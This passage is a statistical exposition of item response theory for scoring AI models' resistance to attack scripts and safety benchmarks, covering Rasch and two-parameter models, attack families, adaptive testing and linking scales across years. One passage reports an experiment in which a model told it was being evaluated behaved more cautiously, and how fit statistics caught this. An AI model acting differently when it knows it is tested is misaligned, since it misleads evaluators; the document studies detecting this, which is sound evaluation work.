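P(withstand) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

This is the Rasch model. When θ equals *b*, the AI model has an even chance of withstanding the script. Each extra unit of resistance multiplies the odds of withstanding it by *e*, or about 2.7.

In R, the formula for this logistic mixed-effects model is `withstood ~ 0 + model + (1 | script)`. The AI-model and script effects are crossed because every script is run against every AI model. Educational testers usually swap the roles, treating test-takers as random draws and giving each question a fixed difficulty, because they have thousands of test-takers and want to reuse the questions.

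When every AI model faces the same scripts, the Rasch model can't change their order. Let *x* be 1 if an AI model withstands a script and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole set of results is the product of terms of the form

*e*^(*x*(θ − *b*)) / (1 + *e*^(θ − *b*)),

in which the results combine with θ only through the sum of the *x*'s. Two AI models that withstand the same number of scripts get the same θ, no matter which scripts those are. For A and B, the Rasch model simply repeats the order of the success rates.

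### Discrimination

The two-parameter model gives each script a discrimination *a* as well:

P(withstand) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

An AI model one unit above a script's difficulty withstands it 62% of the time if *a* = 0.5, 73% if *a* = 1 and 88% if *a* = 2. For a model one unit below, the chances are 38%, 27% and 12%. The outcome of a script with high discrimination depends almost entirely on whether θ exceeds *b*, while the outcome of one with low discrimination depends largely on other factors.

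The estimate of θ now depends on the sum of *a* times *x*, so some scripts count for more than others, and AI models with equal success rates can get different resistances. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), two language models each answered 83.3% of the questions on a common-sense reasoning test correctly, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because one did better on the harder questions. The formula in that paper has a third parameter, for lucky guesses. *Position* (2025) stresses that θ is a quantity the formula defines, not the same as accuracy, and that evaluators who overlook this can misread it.

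Both formulas also assume that the AI models rank in the same order on every script. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that even under the two-parameter model, a higher θ means a better predicted chance on every item. In the example, attacks succeed less often against B overall, so the Rasch model predicts that B is more likely than A to withstand each script, including those in family 5, where four of the five scripts worked against B and none worked against A.

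### Fisher information

For one script, the log-likelihood of θ is *x* ln P + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ is *a*(*x* − P). Fisher information is the variance of this slope:

I(θ) = *a*² P(1 − P).

A script's information measures how much its result can narrow down θ. If the scripts are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total. The table applies this to an AI model with θ = 1 and 100 scripts with *a* = 1.

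| Difficulty of all 100 scripts | Chance of withstanding each | Information per script | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.31 |

About 1,400 of the weakest scripts would be needed to match the precision of 100 scripts with *b* = 1. Doubling the discrimination of those 100 well-matched scripts would halve the standard error to 0.10, but doubling it for the weakest scripts would make them even less useful, because almost none would succeed.

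In percentage points, the result from the weak scripts is more precise. Their expected success rate is 1.8% with a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 50% and 5 points for the well-matched scripts. A hundred weak scripts are good evidence of how often similar scripts succeed, but they give little information about how the AI model would do against stronger ones.

### Two AI models can't calibrate a hundred scripts

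The analysis so far assumes that the scripts' difficulties are known. Suppose an evaluator instead estimates them by fitting the Rasch model to the 200 results for A and B. The 66 scripts that failed against both AI models get a difficulty of minus infinity, and the 14 that worked against both get plus infinity. The other 20 each worked against exactly one AI model. In the Rasch model, a script's estimated difficulty depends only on how many AI models it worked against, so all 20 get the same value, halfway between the two resistances, and the fit only sorts the scripts into three groups that were already visible in the results.

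The Rasch model adds nothing to the comparison either. Under this model, if a script works against only one of the two AI models, the odds that it works against A rather than B are *e*^(θ(B) − θ(A)). There were 16 such scripts against A and 4 against B, so the estimated gap in resistance is ln(16/4) = 1.39, with a standard error of √(1/16 + 1/4) = 0.56. McNemar's test uses the same evidence on a different scale, and it also assumes that the scripts are independent. Estimating all the difficulties together with the resistances would double the gap to 2.77, because two results are too few to determine each script's difficulty.

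The two-parameter model has 200 unknowns, as many as there are results. The scripts' difficulties and discriminations make up 200 in total, and the resistances of the two AI models add two more, but fixing the zero and the unit of the scale removes two.

More runs don't solve the problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that repeated queries may reduce the noise in an AI model's results but don't create new respondents. Enough runs of A and B would give the evaluator two precise points for each script, but a two-parameter curve can pass through almost any two points, so the evaluator couldn't check whether a third AI model would fall on it.

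The information formula also gives a rough idea of how many AI models are needed to estimate a script's difficulty *b*, if the roles of scripts and AI models are reversed. In the Rasch model, the standard error of *b* is at best 2/√N, when all N AI models have resistances close to *b*. That is 0.7 for eight AI models and 0.2 for a hundred. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, errors in both difficulty and discrimination shrank in proportion to 1/√N, so halving them took four times as many AI models.

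Many studies of AI benchmarks have far fewer respondents than a school exam. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated the questions of eleven benchmarks with only 12 language models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions, with difficulties and abilities based on six real benchmarks. It found that the classical fitting methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable difficulty estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

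### What 192 language models were enough for

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used many more respondents: 192 language models, each of which answered 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks once, at temperature 0. Most items are plain requests or questions rather than jailbreaks, so the results bear only indirectly on attack scripts. The team removed unusable items and those on which every language model had the same result, which left 5,067, and then fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark.

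To test the discriminations, they split the language models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of it they kept in the second. With an ordinary fit, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. An item that happens to divide the models in one half perfectly gets a very large discrimination, most of which disappears when the item is tested on other models.

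Regularizing the estimates with priors that pull extreme values towards more ordinary ones raised the retained share to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This makes the estimates more believable, but a higher share doesn't prove that these are the best 25 items, because a prior strong enough to make all discriminations equal would retain 100% without distinguishing between the items. Each half also had up to 96 language models, far more than most red-team comparisons include.

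A simpler option is the Rasch model, which assumes that all attacks have the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it because the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test ruled out equal values on all eight. However, the Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight by BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily. The team attributes this to the size of the penalty. For a benchmark with a few dozen AI models, estimated discriminations are mostly noise, and equal values are probably safer.

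Like a count of scripts, the count of 192 overstates the amount of independent evidence. Alibaba's Qwen series alone contributed 36 of the language models. Takayama and Shimizu caution that related models can violate the independence assumption behind the items' standard errors.

### Difficulty depends on which AI models took the test

Adding the same number to every AI model's resistance θ and every attack's difficulty *b* leaves the predictions unchanged, so evaluators usually fix the scale by setting the average resistance of the tested AI models to zero. A difficulty of 1 therefore has meaning only relative to those AI models.

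Even the ranking of attacks by difficulty can depend on which AI models were tested. Suppose one attack script works against 60% of older models and 10% of newer ones, while another works against 30% of both. If 80% of the tested models are old, the first script succeeds half the time and looks harder to withstand than the second. If only 20% are old, it succeeds 20% of the time and looks easier to withstand. For this reason, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, warn against treating difficulty and discrimination as intrinsic properties of an item. In a summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers likewise say that future models will need their own calibration.

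Results from capability tests are more encouraging. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on language models outside the Mixtral family, then tested the 321 models in that family. Under the strictest of three stopping rules, the average error in estimated ability was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random split. For models released after the calibration set, the error rose to 0.126.

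Attack scripts may become outdated faster than science questions. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a bank of attacks loses value as developers train their models to resist the known ones. If one developer trains against a particular template, attacks based on it become easier to resist for that developer's models only, so no single difficulty value *b* fits every model.

### One resistance or several

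A single θ is a reasonable summary only if AI models that withstand one kind of attack also tend to withstand the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a similar assumption across their eight benchmarks. They used the 134 language models with complete scores, each of which had eight estimated abilities, one per benchmark. A single common factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

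- Refusal strictness is high for language models that refuse harmful requests on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB. The same models tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

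The evidence against a single factor is strong, but the third factor is less certain. When the team fitted the items directly instead of the eight abilities, two dimensions gave the best BIC, but predictions for held-out language models kept improving modestly beyond two. The researchers regard only "at least two" as robust. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks whose judge looks for particular strings of text, so the judge may account for part of what they have in common.

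Two AI models with the same θ can have different weaknesses. A 40-item test could separate all but 41 of the 8,911 pairs of language models on at least one benchmark. The two models in each of those 41 pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 items.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for response patterns that don't fit a single θ, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. In one experiment, they used the system prompt to tell a language model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, a statistic for unlikely patterns flagged 90% of the runs, at a false-positive rate of 10%. When it applied to everything, the statistic flagged only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Comparing θ with its earlier value caught 84%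 of the uniformly cautious runs, but this works only if the earlier value is trustworthy.

### Attack families break the independence assumption

Adding up information across scripts requires local independence, which means that once θ and the difficulties are known, the result on one script doesn't help predict the result on another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists shared prompt templates among the things that can violate this assumption, so scripts from the same attack family are an obvious concern.

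The example clearly violates the independence assumption. Twenty scripts separate A from B, four from each of five families, and the Rasch model gives them all the same difficulty. The four scripts that count against B all come from one family. If the results were independent, the chance that four of the 20 would all fall in the same family would be 5 in 4,845, or about one in a thousand.

Dependence makes the standard errors too small. For example, the 100 well-matched scripts in the table give a standard error of 0.20. If they came from 20 families of five, and the AI model's resistance varied between families around the level its θ implies, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the correct standard error would be about 0.31.

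Near-copies of a script can also distort the discriminations. They tend to succeed against the same AI models, and this overlap can produce high discrimination estimates in the two-parameter model. If 40 of 100 scripts share one template, θ may mainly measure resistance to that template.

One remedy is a testlet model, named after the groups of exam questions that share a reading passage. It adds a term γ for each combination of AI model and family:

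P(withstand) = σ(*a*(θ + γ − *b*)).

When *a* = 1, γ is the model-by-family effect from the mixed-effects regression with its sign reversed, so the regression recommended for comparing A and B is a Rasch model with testlets. *Spatial Dependencies in Item Response Theory* (2025) describes a related method, the bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general trait and on a narrower one for its group. Both models require the evaluator to define the groups in advance.

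A multidimensional model instead gives each AI model several resistances, for example

P(withstand) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*),

where θ₁ might be resistance to role-play and θ₂ resistance to disguised text. This suits weaknesses that several families share, which a testlet model would treat as separate. The extension in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* goes further and places AI models and items in a common space, where distance represents how well an item suits a model.

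These richer models need even more respondents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item-level models with up to about 25,000 parameters to data from 134 language models. Searching for dependence without family labels is also demanding. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives a formal test for whether two items remain correlated after accounting for the latent traits, but a hundred scripts give 4,950 pairs to test. With few AI models, it is more realistic to label the families by hand and use the testlet version of the Rasch model.

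### Short tests and random subsets

Once a bank of items has known difficulties and discriminations, a new AI model doesn't need to face all of them. Computerized adaptive testing chooses the items one at a time:

1. Start with a provisional θ, usually zero.
2. Run the item with the most information at that value.
3. Update θ from the result.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

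Stanford AIMS Lab proposes red-teaming each AI model with 30 to 50 attacks selected from existing scripts. The procedure never rewrites the scripts, so it isn't the same as an adaptive attacker.

Spagliardi and colleagues tried the adaptive test on six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten language models, calibrated the items on the rest, and compared the adaptive test's ranking of those ten with the ranking from the full benchmark. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed for a rank correlation of at least 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items.

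| Benchmark | Language models | Items | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 (target not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

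Adaptive selection clearly helped on the first three benchmarks and slightly on WMDP. On HarmBench, random items did as well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test was ahead with 19 questions (about 0.71 against 0.46), but random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions and the adaptive test never did. Estimating θ from random questions also gave 0.97, so the problem was the selection. Perhaps the 19 language models left for calibration were too few to show which of the 11,435 questions really discriminate.

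Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on three-quarters of their language models and tested on the rest. They built one fixed 25-item test for each factor and compared each test with random sets of items of the same size.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
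| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This seems to conflict with Spagliardi and colleagues' result for HarmBench, but they used different language models and measured success by rank rather than by error in the score. The advantage of adaptive tests fell to between 4% and 21% with 25 items, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

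Adaptive testing therefore offers little gain for a benchmark of a hundred scripts. On SimpleSafetyTests, which is that size, the adaptive test needed 80 fewer responses per new language model, after calibration on 67 others. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the whole benchmark when it is small or the evaluation is a one-off. If evaluators select attack scripts by information, they should set a quota for each family, since inflated discriminations could otherwise fill the test with near-copies.

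### Reproducing a ranking and measuring vulnerability

Both studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's results. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, those results are only measurements of an estimand that the threat model defines. A short test that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces the effects of the judge's errors, the badly chosen goals and the arbitrary number of scripts per family.

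One of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results shows how much the two aims can differ. The combined score that short tests reproduced best, with a rank correlation of 0.96 from 25 items, was the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a reversed OR-Bench-Hard. With that reversal, all three scores rise when a model refuses more, even if the requests it refuses are harmless, so the average is a coherent measure of strictness but a poor measure of safety.

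A high rank correlation is also weak evidence about the order of any particular pair of models. If ten AI models were ranked and first swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on, the rank correlation with the original order would still be 0.94. A short test with a correlation of 0.90 could easily rank A and B the wrong way round.

An evaluator also can't report the share of successful attacks in an adaptive test as an attack success rate. The test selects scripts that the AI model has roughly an even chance of withstanding, so strong and weak AI models can both end up near 50%. To estimate the success rate for the whole bank, the evaluator has to average 1 − σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) over all its scripts, which assumes the formula is accurate for scripts the test didn't use.

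Information also doesn't measure how much damage a script can do. A script that works against every AI model gives no information about which one is more resistant, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting, along with those that never worked. In the example, that rule would delete families 6 and 7, which an attacker would probably try first.

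## Comparing scores from different sets of attacks

So far, models A and B have faced the same 100 scripts. Suppose instead that A is last year's model and scored 30% on last year's scripts, while its successor, B, scored 18% on a new set. B may be harder to break, or the new scripts may be weaker. Neither more runs nor a better confidence interval for either rate will show which is true.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates this problem with computer-security systems and six types of attack. The weak system faces only the three easiest types, and the strong one faces the four hardest. The simulation gives each type a difficulty and a discrimination. With those values, attacks succeed 26% of the time against a weak system with a resistance of 0 and 48% of the time against a strong one with a resistance of 1. Basic phishing, the only type that both systems face, ranks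 them correctly, succeeding 37% of the time against the weak system and 9% against the strong one. An overlap like this makes it possible to link two tests.

If A is still available, the best solution is to run it on the new scripts, because both models then have results on the same set and the earlier methods apply. Linking is necessary when the developer has withdrawn A, or when evaluators want to follow many AI models over several editions of a benchmark.

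### Equating and looser links

School examiners write new versions of a test so that later candidates can't learn the questions from earlier candidates. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) explains that they then have to separate differences between the versions from differences between the candidates.

The strictest way to compare scores from different sets of attacks is equating, which converts the scores so that they are interchangeable. The standard textbook, *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* by Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan, reserves the term for versions of a test that measure the same thing with equal reliability. Frederic Lord, a founder of item response theory, also required that no test-taker have a reason to prefer either version after the conversion. He proved that two tests can meet this standard exactly only if both are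 free of measurement error or they were already interchangeable. In practice, equating is therefore an approximation.

Two sets of attack scripts will rarely meet the requirements for equating, which include testing the same thing and being equally reliable. A set of single messages and a set of ten-message conversations probably test different weaknesses, and a set with five attack families is less reliable than one with twenty. Any conversion between two scales is called linking, even if it doesn't meet these requirements.

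Linking formulas are easy to compute even when they mean very little. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Anyone could still convert one score into the other by matching their averages and spreads, but they would learn almost nothing about a particular AI model from the result. Evaluators should therefore first check whether the AI models that withstand more of one set of attacks also withstand more of the other.

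### Shared models or shared scripts

The zero of a resistance scale is arbitrary, so two separate calibrations usually have different zeros. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports an experiment in which a test-taker's estimate moved by 69% of the spread in scores when only the other test-takers changed. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their safety benchmarks separately, so a θ of 1 on HarmBench has no known relation to a θ of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests. To link two scales, evaluators need something that appears on both.

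Evaluators can run the same AI models on both sets. If the models withstand 80% of the old attacks and 60% of the new ones, the new attacks are harder for them. Li and colleagues point out that language models suit this design better than people do, because they don't tire or improve with practice. But the models have to stay available and unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, lost access to one model version partway through when its provider restricted it. Models with public weights are safer choices because evaluators can keep their own copies.

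The other option is to run different AI models on two sets that share some scripts, called anchor scripts. If this year's models withstand the anchors more often than last year's did, they are probably more resistant. Evaluators can also use the anchors to work out how hard the rest of the new set is.

When two sets of attacks share neither models nor scripts, comparing their scores requires stronger assumptions. Examiners sometimes assign candidates to versions of a test at random and assume that the two groups are equally able. An evaluator with 60 AI models could split them between two sets of attacks in the same way, but could not assume that last year's models and this year's are equally resistant.

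Examiners can also use background information, such as school grades, in place of anchors. Vařejková and colleagues state that this method assumes candidates with the same background would have the same distribution of scores on a given version, whichever group they belong to. For AI models, the background information might be size or capability scores. The assumption then fails if developers changed their safety training between the two years, because two equally capable models may differ greatly in how well they withstand attacks. Vařejková and colleagues also found that background scores can bias the result if they come from different test versions, and they propose equating those scores first. Evaluators would face the same problem because capability benchmarks also have new versions.

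### Aligning the two scales

In the two-parameter model, the chance of withstanding a script depends only on *a*(θ − *b*). For any positive number *A* and any number *B*, these replacements leave every prediction unchanged:

θ → *A*θ + *B*,  *b* → *Ab* + *B*,  *a* → *a*/*A*.

To link two calibrations, evaluators have to find the *A* and *B* that convert values from the new scale to the old one.

**Mean-sigma linking** uses the average and standard deviation (SD) of the anchors' difficulties on each scale:

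*A* = SD(old *b*) / SD(new *b*),
*B* = mean(old *b*) − *A* × mean(new *b*).

If shared AI models provide the link, their θ's replace the *b*'s. In the Rasch model, where all scripts have the same discrimination, *A* is 1 and *B* is the difference between the two averages.

This method treats every difficulty as equally reliable. Suppose one of ten anchors is an attack so weak that almost every AI model withstands it, and its difficulty comes out as −4 on one scale and −6 on the other. The difference of 2 moves the average by 0.2. But a model with θ = 0 would withstand the attack 98.2% of the time under one value and 99.8% under the other, so the disagreement hardly matters in practice.

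**Characteristic-curve linking** avoids this problem by comparing predicted results instead of difficulties. For each calibration, the evaluator adds up the chances of withstanding each anchor at every value of θ, which gives a curve of the expected number withstood. The evaluator then chooses the *A* and *B* that bring the two curves as close together as possible over the range where the AI models lie. Martha Stocking and Lord devised the best-known version. The weak anchor in the example hardly affects the fit, because its two difficulties predict almost the same results.

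**Joint calibration** fits the results from both years together, leaving untested combinations blank, and gives each anchor a single difficulty. This uses the data efficiently, but every new batch of results changes the old estimates. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak et al., 2026) avoids this by keeping the anchors at their old values and estimating only the new items. Both methods give each anchor only one difficulty, so evaluators can't compare separate values from the two years. For a small benchmark, it is worth calibrating each year separately first, because a disagreement between an anchor's two values can reveal that the anchor has changed.

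### A link through ten anchors

Suppose ten anchor scripts have an average difficulty of −0.2 on last year's scale and +0.3 on this year's, and both years use the Rasch model. Then

*B* = −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5,

so every value from the new calibration shifts by −0.5. A new AI model with a resistance of 1.4 on this year's scale is at 0.9 on last year's. If its predecessor was at 1.1, the new model looked more resistant before the link and looks slightly less resistant after it.

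The ten anchors won't all have shifted by the same amount. If their shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average shift has a standard error of 0.8/√10 = 0.25, which is called the linking error. If the ten anchors come from two attack families, and scripts in a family shift together, there are only two independent observations and the linking error is 0.8/√2 = 0.57. Near the middle of the scale, a linking error of 0.25 corresponds to about 6 percentage points in the chance of withstanding a script, and 0.57 to about 14.

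The table adds this to the errors in the two resistances. Each resistance has an assumed standard error of 0.20, which is what 100 independent, well-matched scripts would give.

| Independent anchors | Linking error | Standard error of the gap between the two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The 0.2 gap between the two AI models is smaller than the standard error in every row. More new scripts would make the estimate of the new model's resistance more precise but would not change the linking error.

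Linking error affects all of this year's AI models equally, so it cancels out when evaluators compare two of them. It matters most for claims about progress, such as the claim that this year's models are harder to break than last year's.

A standard deviation of 0.8 is about what estimation error alone would produce if no anchor had really changed. With 12 AI models a year, each script's estimated difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.58, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error √2 times as large.

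### How anchor scripts fail

An anchor is useful only if it is as hard to withstand this year as it was last year. Developers who train their models to resist known attacks break this condition, and public scripts can also end up in training data. Maple and colleagues warn that training against public prompts inflates scores without making models more robust, so they keep their own attack set private. The effect on a link can be larger than the effect on a score. Suppose developers trained this year's AI models against all ten anchors, which lowered the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale from 0.8 to the 0.3 in the example. The correct shift would be −1.0, which puts the new model at 0.4. The link gives 0.9, because the models' success against ten familiar scripts makes the other scripts look harder than they are. Every AI model tested this year gets the same undeserved increase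 of 0.5, including any whose developer never saw the anchors.

A new judge can also make an anchor unreliable, even if the script stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading a judge to a newer version from the same family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. If a new judge counts more borderline responses as successful attacks, the anchors look stronger and the link places this year's AI models too low. Evaluators can correct for this by having the new judge assess last year's stored responses, without rerunning last year's AI models. The researchers did something similar with a fixed set of 20 essays, which detected four of the five shifts they had found between versions.

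Shared AI models partly protect against a change of judge. If the new judge is equally stricter with every AI model, the new scripts look harder for the shared models too, so the link corrects for the change. The link can't correct for a judge that is stricter with some AI models than with others. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such a judge to a test question that works differently for different groups.

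### Finding the anchors that changed

Examiners call this differential item functioning. A question shows it when people from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering correctly. For anchor scripts, the two groups are last year's AI models and this year's. With separate calibrations, a simple test works as follows:

1. Subtract each anchor's old difficulty from its new one to get its shift.
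2. Compare each shift with the average of the others, taking the standard errors into account.
3. Set aside any anchor that clearly differs, and recalculate the average.
4. Repeat until the list of anchors stops changing.

Suppose that nine of the ten anchors in the example had an average shift of +0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.52, and that the tenth had a shift of −1.3. The ten shifts together still have an average of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, as above. The tenth script has become much easier to withstand relative to the others, perhaps because developers patched their models against it. Excluding it lowers the new AI model's resistance from 0.9 to 0.7 and the linking error from 0.25 to 0.17.

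Even so, the evidence that the tenth anchor changed is not conclusive. A *t* test against the other nine gives p = 0.0065, or 0.065 after the Bonferroni correction for ten anchors. With so few anchors, a test will miss most smaller changes. Removing the most extreme anchor also makes the remaining ones look more consistent, so the error of 0.17 may be too low. It is safer to set the rule for removing anchors in advance and report the result with and without the doubtful ones.

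The test is harder to interpret when anchors fall into families. Suppose five anchors from one family each shifted by +1.3 and five from another each shifted by −0.3. The average shift is still 0.5, but the new AI model's score would be 0.1 based on the first family and 1.7 based on the second. The test shows that the two families give different results, but not which result to trust.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses three rounds of a similar procedure to find items that behave consistently across families of language models. It uses these items to check rankings, not to link scales, but one of its precautions is useful for linking too. It splits the developers into two halves and uses the models from one half to choose the items that score the other, so a developer's results can't influence which items count for its own models.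 In an attack benchmark, this would prevent a developer that had patched certain scripts from making those scripts look stable.

None of these tests can detect a change that affects all the anchors equally. If the correct shift is *s* and every anchor has also changed by δ, each one shows a shift of *s* + δ. The tests use only the differences between anchors, where *s* and δ cancel out. For example, ten anchors that all became 0.5 easier to withstand would still look consistent with each other.

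Choosing the most stable items doesn't solve this. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of a benchmark with the English one, using as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages. Researchers can then test whether particular items behave differently from the rest. But if translation made all the anchors harder by the same amount, the added difficulty would be mistaken for a difference in the language models' ability.

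To detect a common change, evaluators need a second link that doesn't depend on the anchors. They could run a few of last year's AI models on this year's full set. If the estimate of *B* is −1.0 from those models and −0.5 from the anchors, the anchors have probably become easier for this year's AI models as a group, or the new judge is more lenient. Rejudging last year's stored responses would help to distinguish these explanations. Both estimates have error, so only a large difference between them is good evidence of a common change.

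### Links between AI benchmarks so far

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) pointed out that ability estimates from the first and second versions of Hugging Face's language model leaderboard weren't comparable, and suggested that a benchmark partly shared by both versions could link them. Several research teams have since linked AI benchmarks, though almost all of this work concerns capabilities.

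ATLAS, the adaptive test that Li and colleagues released in November 2025, used shared models to link parts of the same benchmark. Calibrating thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers split each of five benchmarks into subsets of at least 100 questions and calibrated each subset separately. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had 50 subsets, each with its own scale. Every language model had answered every question, so the researchers could align the scales by mean-sigma linking, with 3,467 shared models for HellaSwag and up to 4,680 for the other benchmarks. With so many shared models, the linking error is very small. The design also avoids the problem of anchors that change over time, because the subsets come from the same data.

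Habba and colleagues linked benchmarks that arrive one after another. They simulated this sequence with results from 395 language models on six benchmarks and from 428 models on 57 subject tests. With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, their method predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. Anchor questions that covered the full range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than the most discriminating questions. The method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable on the six benchmarks, but only 25 on the subject tests.

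An attack benchmark of a hundred scripts is too small for 100 anchors. Some of the 57 subject tests also have only about a hundred questions. With ten anchors per test, the predicted ranking of the language models had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ranking from the full tests, compared with 0.68 from averaging the results on ten random questions.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used joint calibration to link whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. Each AI model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. To fix the scale, the team set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained 71% of the variation on average.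 The team also found that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few AI models have done well on them yet.

A single capability value works fairly well because scores on different capability benchmarks are strongly correlated. Safety benchmarks don't share a single factor, so a single safety value would probably work less well.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined how well two sets of scores can be linked when only a few systems have taken both tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, scores each system by how long people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. It measured seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between the two versions was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Adding a constant to the logarithms of the old scores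 would convert them properly only if the slope were 1, which is outside that interval.

The slope matters for attack benchmarks too. If the slope in the example with ten anchors were 1.2 instead of 1, the new AI model would be at 1.12 on the old scale instead of 0.9, slightly above its predecessor's 1.1. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 to 31 shared AI systems, if they were as spread out and noisy as those in the two links Costa studied. The other link, between two general-knowledge tests, had a slope of 0.98 on the log-odds scale and 1.31 in percentage points. Costa doesn't regard this link as equating, because the newer test has different content and requires more reasoning.

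*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) appears to be the only study that has tried linking with attacks. One of its four scales measures how well language models refuse harmful requests, many of which are combined with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers ran each item 40 times on nine reference models with public weights and used the results to place 293 anchor items on a Rasch scale. When they left out one reference model at a time, an anchor's difficulty typically moved by 0.12, and one in twenty moved by more than 0.44. These shifts partly cancelled out across the 293 anchors, so the resistance of the omitted model never moved by more than 0.034.

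When Wang and colleagues tested five new language models, three were more resistant than any of the nine reference models. For each of these three, they created about 50 harder items and ran them on the reference models to place the items on the existing scale. This changed the estimate for the most resistant model from 3.60 to 3.28, with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error treats the new items' difficulties as known, so it leaves out the linking error. The reference models ranged only from −0.76 to 1.05. For an item with a difficulty of 3.28, the Rasch formula gives the best of them a 10% chance of withstanding it and the weakest a 2% chance. The difficulty estimates for the new items therefore depend on rare outcomes and on the assumption that the formula holds well beyond the reference models' range.

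This work extends one scale with items from the same procedure, which is easier than linking attack sets from different years. It doesn't test what happens when developers patch the anchors or evaluators replace the judge. Maple and colleagues plan to cover a wider range of attacks and use a better judge in the next version of their benchmark. The eight AI models they have tested could link the two versions, but that is far fewer than Costa's estimate of 23 to 31.

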